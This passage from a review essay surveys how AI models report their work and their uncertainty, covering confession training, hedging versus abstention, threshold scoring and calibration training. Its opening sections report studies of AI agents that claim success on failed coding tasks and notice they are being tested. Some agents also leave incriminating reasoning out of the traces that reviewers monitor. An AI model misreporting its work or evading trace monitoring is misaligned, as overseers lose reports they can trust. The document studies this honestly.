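However, the models sometimes recognized that they were in a test. Signs of this appeared in GPT-6 Sol's reasoning traces in 4.76% of attempts, in Astra's in 8.83% and in GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.56%, compared with 0.75% in the original work. A model that reports more honestly when it suspects a test would do worse in practice. When OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the three models had shown such signs, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison covers serious misbehavior in general,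 and the models may have had suspicions they never wrote down.

OpenAI identified misbehavior in these coding tasks by having a reviewer judge the reasoning traces. A trace can reveal that an agent knew a test had failed, but the model writes the trace and may leave this out. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its traces, so a fall in the number of flags could partly reflect less revealing traces. A tool's record of a failed test avoids this problem because the model doesn't write it.

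#### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic gives its models a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing, and asks for a summary. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's published results, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time. The rate was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Since the session record contains the failures, a summary that claims success contradicts information the model was given. A model might still overlook a failure in a long session, which would make the summary insincere without intent to deceive.

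*Honesty & Hallucinations* describes another check, for what Anthropic calls input hallucinations. These occur when a model claims to have a tool it wasn't given or invents the contents of a missing input. Researchers can detect both by comparing the reply with the prompt, which shows what the model received.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz also finds considerable improvement in honesty, especially in agents. He notes that the model became somewhat worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. He thinks this is probably because Anthropic removed some training against such attacks to avoid encouraging dishonesty. If so, developers may have to give up some security to get more honest reports.

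Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the company's newest model has the best results so far on an automated audit of behavior in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also extended its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, to longer tasks and impossible ones. Impossible tasks are a useful test of sincerity because any report of success must be false. But a combined score for many kinds of behavior doesn't show how often the model misreports its work. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 before its release for its ability to speed up AI research. METR says its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment, so the summary provides no outside check on Anthropic's claim.

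### Training models to confess

The follow-up question in MASK asked GPT-4o for a kind of confession, and developers can also train models to confess. Yona and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joglekar and co-authors, which found that training could get models to admit to intentionally violating safety rules, but that this did not carry over to hallucinations, the false claims that models present as true.

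A confession could save a reviewer from searching thousands of lines of a log for one skipped test. But it is another statement by the same model, so it needs checking too. Suppose an agent misreports its work in 20 of 100 sessions. It confesses in 18 of those, but also in 8 of the 80 sessions where its report was accurate. The confessions catch 90% of the false reports, but almost a third of the confessions are false. A reviewer would have to compare the agent's statements with the logs to find the missed cases and the false confessions.

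Yona and colleagues argue that confessions fail for hallucinations because a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally. The assistant that found a kettle for $40 but reported $55 has the correct price in its context. A model that would give the same wrong birth year for a novelist every time may have no comparable record of the correct year.

That explanation probably goes too far if it means that models have no information about such errors. Yona and colleagues report that confidence signals typically separate right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85, well above chance. A model with such a signal could report that an answer is doubtful, even if it couldn't reliably identify the answer as wrong. The failure to carry over might also result from the training, since learning to report a broken rule does not necessarily teach a model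 to report that its memory is unreliable.

The two kinds of confession also need different supervision. A trainer can teach an agent to admit that it skipped a test by comparing the admission with the tool log, but needs the correct year to teach a model to admit that it invented a birth year. With enough corrections of this kind, the model might learn which subjects it tends to get wrong and become more modest about them. But even a model that confessed to every insincerity would not mention its honest mistakes, because it believes those answers are correct.

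## Whether to answer, hedge or abstain

A model that is unsure of an answer can state it flatly, hedge it or decline to give it. Yona and colleagues argue that it should give a hedged answer to factual questions, and that developers are more likely to achieve sincere hedging than to eliminate errors. Their argument starts with the drawbacks of declining to answer.

### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

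A model's right and wrong answers overlap in confidence, so any cutoff that withholds errors also withholds right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence scores and a 25% error rate to estimate how many right answers it loses when it raises its cutoff until errors fall to 5%. The table shows their results per 100 questions.

| AUROC of the confidence scores | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Abstentions | Right answers lost |
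|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no abstention | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 52% |
| 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | over 71 | 5 | under 24 | under 5% |

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model answers 41 of every 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, so 12% of the answers users see would be wrong. With the same distributions, reducing that 12% to 5% would mean losing more than 95% of the right answers, although this result depends heavily on the shape the researchers chose for the distributions.

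In the reviewed literature, AUROCs for factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors, for example, reported an average of 0.79 across 30 model-task pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which resemble the obscure facts that cause the most trouble.

One objection is that models may represent truth internally, in which case better probes could find a stronger signal. Yona and colleagues reply that this would require a single representation of truth covering even the most obscure facts. They doubt one exists, partly because probes trained to detect true statements generalize poorly. But other signals have scored above 0.85. The small rating model in *Pinocchio* reached 0.88, and the internal confidence of a small vision-language model reached 0.92 on clean images. Both figures come from other kinds of test and are below 0.95, so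 they weaken the case for pessimism but don't refute it.

### Hedging instead of withholding

If a model's intrinsic confidence in each of 100 answers is 60%, and that confidence is calibrated, 60 of the answers are right. Abstaining on all 100 would avoid 40 errors but lose 60 right answers. Yona and colleagues would have the model give each answer with a hedge that conveys about 60% confidence. They use the word "hallucination" only for errors that a model states confidently, so they would call the 40 hedged errors hypotheses for the user to consider.

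The new definition doesn't reduce the number of errors. A user who can't check the answers and would be badly harmed by a wrong one has to ignore the whole group, and loses the same 60 right answers. Hedging still helps because it lets the user decide instead of the model, and users differ in how much an error would harm them and how easily they can check. A historian looking for leads in an archive might want all 100 answers, while a nurse checking a dose might want none.

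Hedges help only if they vary with the model's confidence, because the same hedge on every answer would not tell readers which answers to check. Yona and colleagues therefore require each hedge to reflect the model's confidence in that answer. Even perfectly sincere hedges can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the confidence they report, so if the model's intrinsic confidence has an AUROC of 0.71, the hedges will too.

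Models' unprompted hedges are much less informative than that. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. The models were also poor at saying what they were unsure about. When questions lacked necessary context, they stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted.

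### Whether sincere hedging is easier to achieve

Yona and colleagues argue that sincere hedging is feasible because it requires only information inside the system. If the model's confidence in an answer is 0.6, it only has to detect that value and choose words that match it, without checking whether the value is accurate.

The best support for this claim is that a developer can measure the gap between the confidence a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence on any question, even one nobody can answer, whereas correcting a factual error requires knowing the correct answer.

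However, a model may not be able to use a figure that researchers can compute from it. Intrinsic confidence depends on repeated answers, and a model writing its first answer hasn't produced the others, so it has to predict them. A developer could run the model 20 more times and add the hedge afterwards, but this would multiply the compute needed for every reply. To hedge sincerely in a single run, the model needs a stored signal that predicts its consistency. The experiments on Gemma found a stored evaluation of the answer, but Kumaran's later work suggests that this evaluation partly reflects the model's readiness to stand by the answer, which is different from consistency.

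The developer also has to decide which internal measure a word like "probably" should match. An internal standard avoids disputes about the facts, but in reasoning models, the three measures that Gani and colleagues compared sometimes disagreed about whether the same model was overconfident or too cautious.

Sincere hedging is therefore plausibly the easier aim, but the argument shows only that nothing rules it out in principle. It also gives little indication of how useful the hedges would be, because that depends on how well intrinsic confidence tracks accuracy.

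### Errors made with high confidence

Sincere hedging can't flag an error when the model's intrinsic confidence in the wrong answer is high. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with an intrinsic confidence of 95%. If that confidence is calibrated, 50 of the answers are wrong, but if only 80% are right, 200 are wrong, and a sincere model states all 200 with near certainty. The 60% example avoids this problem because it assumes the model is calibrated, but training a model as an assistant tends to weaken calibration.

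Yona and colleagues accept that only more knowledge can remove these "honest mistakes". Lowering the stated confidence to 80% would make the model modest but insincere.

Search tools can supply missing knowledge, but confident errors can keep an agent from using them well. Yona and colleagues want an agent to search when it is unsure and to weigh what it finds against its own beliefs. An agent that is confidently wrong about a birth year would have no reason to look it up, and it might trust its memory even if it found the right year in a document. When errors could have serious consequences, requiring a search regardless of the agent's confidence would be safer.

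### Scoring that rewards abstention

Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of them at OpenAI, make the case for abstention in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing. A right answer typically earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring.

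The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

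p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3, which is also the figure in the journal version.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

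The same rule shows when withholding answers is worth its cost. The next table scores the simulated models over 100 questions.

| Policy | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 0 | −150 |
| Abstain until errors reach 5%, AUROC 0.71 | 31 | 21 | −9 |
| Abstain until errors reach 5%, AUROC 0.85 | 49 | 39 | 9 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

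At a threshold of 0.5, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 does better by answering everything than by following a cautious policy that discards half its right answers. At 0.75, the cautious policy does better. At 0.9, even the cautious policy does worse than answering nothing, because only 88% of the answers it gives are right. A model that adjusted its cutoff to each threshold would do better than these fixed policies.

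No single confidence threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. They want tests to tell the model the threshold, even if the value is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI says in its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. Yona and colleagues could accept that, since they object to the number of right answers a model would lose by abstaining.

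Threshold scoring also penalizes confident errors, unlike a check of sincerity. The model with 95% intrinsic confidence and 80% accuracy would get a perfect faithfulness score if its wording conveyed 95% confidence. With a threshold of 0.9, it would lose an average of one point per answer.

The scoring has no category for hedges, however. "Probably 1961, but I'm not sure" might count as an answer or as an abstention, depending on the marker. Kalai and colleagues concede that the three categories are incomplete. A stated percentage solves the problem, because a marking program can treat an answer given at 60% as an answer for every threshold below 0.6 and as an abstention for every threshold above it. An equivalent version of the scoring gives 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, that score equals

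(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2

For models of equal accuracy, rewarding good abstention at every threshold amounts to rewarding a good Brier score. The main advantage of hedging is that users can each apply their own threshold when the model states well-judged percentages.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The scoring could change how developers train models, but current models don't reliably follow the rule when a prompt states it. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

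Models can fail this test because they misjudge their chances or because they don't act on their own judgment. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides evidence of the second problem. The models still rarely abstained as penalties rose, and telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. Applying the best threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved scores on a set of very hard questions, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not used in deciding whether to answer.

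In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B abstained more often when instructed to use a higher confidence threshold, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. When given no threshold, it tended to abstain only if its confidence was below about 39%.

A model that abstains more isn't necessarily following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

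The models were withholding too many answers. With the extra line and a threshold of 0.5, they answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon also had a program decide whether to answer, based on the probability each model gave to its own answer being true, corrected using questions with known answers. This method answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy and scored higher for all 12 versions.

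The correction didn't always carry over to new questions. When Moon fitted it on general trivia and applied it to a set with many obscure subjects, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than always abstaining. The models were small, so the figures may not apply to leading ones, but the same danger exists whenever a developer sets a cutoff on one kind of question and uses it on another.

### How users respond to hedges

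A common objection to hedging is that users prefer decisive answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which hedged wording lowered people's trust, while confident wording raised it even when the answer was wrong. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative writing, and that a hedge can be confined to one doubtful date or line of code. Such limits would make hedges less annoying, but a developer that trains on user ratings would still have a commercial incentive to remove them if users rate confident replies more highly. Ordinary benchmarks similarly give developers a reason to discourage abstention.

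Users may also prefer something other than what helps them. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-authors with answers to search queries. First-person hedges made users' own answers more accurate, but also made users less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. Hedges are meant to lower confidence in doubtful answers, but hedging an answer that the model almost always gets right may lead users to reject correct information.

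## Training models to state their own confidence

A hedge or percentage is useful only if it varies with the model's certainty or accuracy, and prompting has at best improved this slightly. Developers can instead train the model with a target confidence for each answer. For modesty, the target is whether the answer was right; for sincerity, it is the model's intrinsic confidence, which developers usually estimate from repeated answers.

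Developers need questions with known answers to train a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy. If the target is the model's intrinsic confidence, they need only questions and the model itself. Neither target is enough by itself, because a model can match its accuracy just by learning which subjects it gets wrong, and a model that matches its intrinsic confidence still states errors without hedging when it makes them consistently.

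### Why a squared penalty favors the true probability

Suppose a model's answer has a chance p of being right, and the model states a confidence of c. The Brier penalty is (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c. The term before it is zero when c equals p and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true chance of being right.

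A penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome lacks this property. Its expected value is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c. The table compares the two penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Expected squared penalty | Expected plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

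The plain penalty is lowest at 100%, so it would teach the model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The squared penalty rewards a model for varying its confidence only if the model can distinguish its easy questions from its hard ones. If it can't, it does best by stating its average accuracy every time.

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several replies to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. If the score were only a Brier penalty, the model could get a perfect score by giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence in each.

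Mehul Damani and co-authors avoid this in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). As Wang and colleagues describe it, the reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. A right answer therefore earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c², which gives an expected reward of

p² − (c − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating p as its confidence. That maximum is p², so being right more often also raises the reward.

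*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with the same reward on factual questions. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always stated 35.8% would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model had learned more than its average accuracy. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

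The training seems to have improved how the model uses information it already had. Before training, the hidden states that produced the confidence figure corresponded to high values for right and wrong answers alike. Afterward, they corresponded to low values for many wrong answers, though the model's hidden states changed little overall. This fits the finding that Gemma stores an evaluation of its answer that its ratings only partly reflect.

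Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning when it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and nothing with it. Using the marker therefore pays when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

which means when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Like threshold scoring, this reward teaches the model which side of a cutoff it is on and not how sure it is. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy rose too, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of replies that ended with the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Better formatting could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

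### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts reasoning or after it reaches an answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that these are estimates of different things and need different targets. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds six times. Before reasoning, it can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, so the target is 75% for all eight attempts. Afterward, it can judge the specific answer it reached, so the target is 100% for each of the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones.

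CALIBER trains a model to give both figures in one reply. Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of other methods. The table gives results for the smaller model and uses the later figure for CALIBER. SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, tests whether the training carries over to a very different task.

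| Target for stated confidence | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Right, mathematics | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% | 0.720 |
| None, reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.789 |
| Before: success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.661 |
| After: this answer's result (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.546 |
| After: success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.464 |
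| After: average of the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.540 |
| Both figures (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.296 |

Rewarding only right answers made the model slightly more accurate but left its stated confidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. CALIBER had the lowest calibration error on mathematics and was about two points less accurate than the most accurate method. Training on mathematics evidently does not prevent overconfidence about obscure facts. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 5% right, its confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 30 points.

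Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets to test whether it matters which one is used for which figure. In theory, the swap should make the earlier figure only slightly less accurate. As argued above, the best confidence to state before reasoning is the success rate, even if the penalty uses a single result, though a single result is a noisier target. The later figure should get worse by more, because a target shared by all eight attempts doesn't reward the model for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

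The swap made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics, where ECE was 0.024 with swapped targets and 0.028 with matched ones. The larger model did much worse with swapped targets (0.087 against 0.022). Both models also had higher ECE with swapped targets on all three sets of questions that differed from the training data. The swap may not explain the whole difference, because the swapped and matched versions also began with different training stages.

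### Models' habitual confidence values

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%. The figures clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

They also showed mathematically why such habits persist. If a model states confidence value i with probability πᵢ, training changes its preference for that value in proportion to

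πᵢ × (expected reward for value i − average expected reward)

Suppose the right figure is 40%, but the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 40% in the remaining one. With a Brier penalty, the push toward 40% is about 0.003. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. A model that almost never states low confidence therefore learns to do so very slowly.

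When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its confidence remained concentrated on a few values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR still improved the average AUROC on eight mathematics tests, which was 0.82 with RLCR and 0.72 without it.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, broadens the range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own result. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, right answers get a target of 90% and wrong ones 40%, so the average target still matches the success rate. They then select equal numbers of replies for each target value and train the model to state those targets. The model learns confidence from all the replies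 but reasoning only from the correct ones.

Starting RLCR from this point lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and raised AUROC on both. CalibSFT alone did less well. On other subjects it reduced ECE, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model still needed reinforcement learning to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

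Training a model to express its intrinsic confidence can be simpler because the model's own answers supply the targets. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduce Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sample ten answers to each question, measure how often the other nine agree with each one, and add a hedge that expresses that level of agreement. They then train the model on the hedged answers.

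Suppose six of ten answers name one director and four name another. Each majority answer agrees with five of the other nine (56%), which corresponds to "likely" in the researchers' table of hedges. Each minority answer agrees with three of the other nine (33%), which corresponds to "somewhat doubtful". All ten hedged answers go into the training data, so the model should keep naming the first director 60% of the time and the second 40%, while learning to hedge each name differently.

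The table shows the cMFG faithfulness scores on PopQA. Eikema and colleagues either had another language model work the hedge into the answer or added a sentence such as "It is likely."

| Model | Untuned | Untuned, told to hedge | FUT, woven in | FUT, added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

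With woven hedges, both OLMo models scored above 0.75, the limit for a model that always uses the same wording. This is some evidence that their hedges follow their certainty. OLMo 2 13B scored almost as well on two other sets of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. But the researchers scored the hedges with the same table of meanings they had used to create the training data, so the scores show that the models learned this table, not that every reader would interpret the hedges the same way.

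The method can also produce odd replies. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model said it was "unlikely" that a particular person had. This is sincere if few of the model's other answers to the question name that person, but it would seem strange to someone who wants a name.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning gives a model examples to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead reward the model when its stated confidence matches its intrinsic confidence. Their method, RLMF, also uses the model's ability to predict how well it has matched the two, which they call metacognition.

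#### How the reward works

The model first learns to state a confidence between 0 and 1 after each sentence of its reply. During reinforcement learning, it writes 32 replies to each question. To measure each sentence's intrinsic confidence, a judge model checks whether the sentence is consistent with the other replies.

Suppose a reply has two sentences with stated confidences of 0.90 and 0.60, and their intrinsic confidences are 0.85 and 0.30. The faithfulness reward is the average of one minus the squared gap:

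[(1 − 0.05²) + (1 − 0.30²)] / 2 = 0.954

This reward has a weight of 12 in the total reward. Accuracy and calibration against accuracy each have a weight of 1, and two rewards for correct formatting each have a weight of 3.

The researchers then ask the model, in a separate prompt, how sure it is that its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. They compare this prediction with the share of sentences in which the gap was below 0.10. In the example, that share is 0.5, because only one of the two sentences was close enough. If the reply's faithfulness reward is above the average for the 32 replies, they multiply its lead over that average by

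2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

A prediction of 0.5 would double the lead, and a prediction of 1 would multiply it by 1.75. A completely wrong prediction leaves the lead unchanged, so poor self-assessment never reduces it. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no extra weight.

Liu and colleagues also use self-assessment to choose training questions. The model answers PopQA questions with hedges and rates how well its wording matches its certainty. They train on the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

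#### Scores on ten tasks

The ten test tasks include trivia, school science, mathematics, language comprehension, unanswerable questions and hallucination detection. The table gives the average cMFG* score over all ten. cMFG* is the version of the faithfulness score that adjusts for the range of confidence a model shows.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Qwen3-8B: cMFG* | Qwen3-8B: right |
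|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, confidence in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

With the MetaFaith prompt and little or no reasoning, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The RLMF models also scored 0.82 and 0.81 on the original cMFG when they gave numbers. Both of these scores exceed the 0.75 limit for a fixed level of confidence, which is better evidence than a high cMFG* alone that stated confidence follows intrinsic confidence.

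The reported gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning matches Qwen3-8B's results, which were 0.51 with standard training and 0.83 with RLMF. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rise from 0.77 to 0.84 is only 9%. Standard training left Qwen less faithful than it was before training. It scored 0.75 on PopQA, the task it trained on, but 0.20 on detecting hallucinations. RLMF scored 0.85 and 0.82 on the same tasks, so most of its advantage came from generalizing better to other tasks. Standard training reached 0.62 when Liu and colleagues chose Qwen's training questions using an average of 20 self-ratings, and RLMF's gain over that result would be 34%.

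The result also depends on design details. For Llama, lowering the permitted gap from 0.10 to 0.05 reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.74. Using the plain difference between predicted and actual faithfulness instead of its square reduced it to 0.77, no better than standard training. Liu and colleagues compared many such versions on the test tasks they used for the main results, so the best version's advantage may be smaller on new tasks.

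The models had also seen questions from all ten tasks before the reinforcement learning, which used only PopQA. They first learned the format from 200 questions per task, labeled with their measured intrinsic confidence. That first stage alone raised Llama's score from 0.60 to 0.72.

Liu and colleagues report that the models became better at predicting their own faithfulness during training. This could reflect better self-assessment, but a model that always predicted success would also become more accurate as its replies became more faithful.

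Human annotators compared RLMF's hedged replies with those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and judged how varied, natural, helpful and suitable for the context the hedges were. RLMF won between 95% and 98% of the time on each criterion, with an average of 96%. The annotators didn't judge whether the hedges matched the model's certainty, so these results provide little evidence about sincerity.

### Whether the training produces sincerity

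#### Training and scoring on the same measure

Liu and colleagues use the same method and judge model to estimate intrinsic confidence in training and testing. If the judge tends to treat answers that differ only in wording as contradictions, the model can learn to state low confidence on questions that produce such answers. The model would then score well by predicting the judge's mistakes.

The high scores still show that the models learned to predict the measured consistency of new answers, which is useful in itself. But another measure of confidence could give a different result, as it did for the reasoning models that Gani and colleagues tested. Scoring the trained models with token probabilities or another judge would show how much of the gain depends on this measure.

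A model can also earn the faithfulness reward by making its answers more uniform instead of lowering its stated confidence, which would make it no more reliable. The rewards for accuracy and calibration discourage this, though each has only a twelfth of the faithfulness reward's weight.

#### A second model writes the hedges

The trained model gives its confidence only as numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then rewrites the reply, choosing from up to 20 hedges that people associate with each narrow range of confidence. Most of the annotators' preference for RLMF may therefore come from Gemini's writing and its larger choice of hedges, since Faithful Uncertainty Tuning has only nine.

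The faithfulness comes mainly from the trained model, because the scores were already 0.84 and 0.83 before Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote anything. Gemini also scores the final wording for decisiveness, so its scores could be biased toward its own hedges. Liu and colleagues got similar scores with GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-8B as rewriters, so such bias is less likely to explain the result.

With this arrangement, sincerity is a property of the whole system. If the trained model outputs a confidence of 0.6 and the rewriter turns it into "almost certainly", the user receives an insincere answer even though the model's number was correct. A developer can detect such errors by comparing logged numbers with the final wording.

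#### Labels that go out of date

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning takes its labels from the model as it was before tuning. Suppose the model gave three different birthplaces for a novelist before tuning, so the training taught it to say "possibly". If a later update teaches it the right birthplace, its answers will agree, but it may keep the old hedge. If an update instead makes a reliable answer less stable, the model may still give that answer without a hedge.

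The tuning itself is unlikely to make many labels outdated, because it is designed to leave the distribution of answers unchanged. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 38% after this tuning, so the model's knowledge or way of answering must sometimes change considerably. RLMF avoids outdated labels during training by remeasuring consistency from the current model's replies. Updates after training can make its learned confidence outdated too.

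How serious this is depends on whether the model has learned to read its own certainty or only to hedge on obscure subjects. Its hedges should change with its knowledge only in the first case. Good results on new sets of questions fit both explanations. A direct test would teach a tuned model some new facts, stated without hedges, and check whether it becomes more confident about those facts but not about equally obscure ones it wasn't taught.

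Another solution is to repeat the tuning after each update, which is practical for small models. Eikema and colleagues needed about 15 hours to create the data and 2.5 hours to tune a model on one Nvidia H100 processor.

### When the two targets conflict

Liu and colleagues describe the tension between faithfulness and calibration as inherent, and say that the right priority depends on the use. It arises whenever intrinsic confidence differs from accuracy. Take the earlier example of a model whose answers agree 60% of the time but are right 40% of the time. For a one-sentence answer, RLMF gives faithfulness 12 times the weight of calibration, so, leaving aside the extra weight for self-assessment, the best confidence to state is

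(12 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.40) / 13 = 0.585

The model's stated confidence would be less than 2 points from its intrinsic confidence but more than 18 points above its accuracy. With equal weights, it would state 50%.

The experiments don't show a consistent conflict between faithfulness and calibration. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, RLMF improved the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen but worsened it from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama. These scores compare accuracy with the model's intrinsic confidence, not its stated confidence. In a preliminary test on Llama, removing the reward for calibration made both faithfulness and the Brier score slightly worse. The two goals can therefore support each other when training brings intrinsic confidence closer to accuracy.

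Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, use the targets one after the other. Their method, EliCal, first trains a small addition to a model to predict how consistent the model's answers will be, using more than 560,000 questions and no answer key. It then adjusts those predictions using 1,000 questions with known answers. They report that EliCal achieved about 98% of the performance of training with correct answers for the whole set. It also worked better on an unfamiliar test than training on correct answers alone.

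Intrinsic confidence is a good starting point because it tends to rise and fall with accuracy, even when it is too high. After the adjustment, though, the prediction estimates accuracy and may no longer match the model's consistency. EliCal's added component produces the figure before the model answers, so a developer would still have to put it into the reply.

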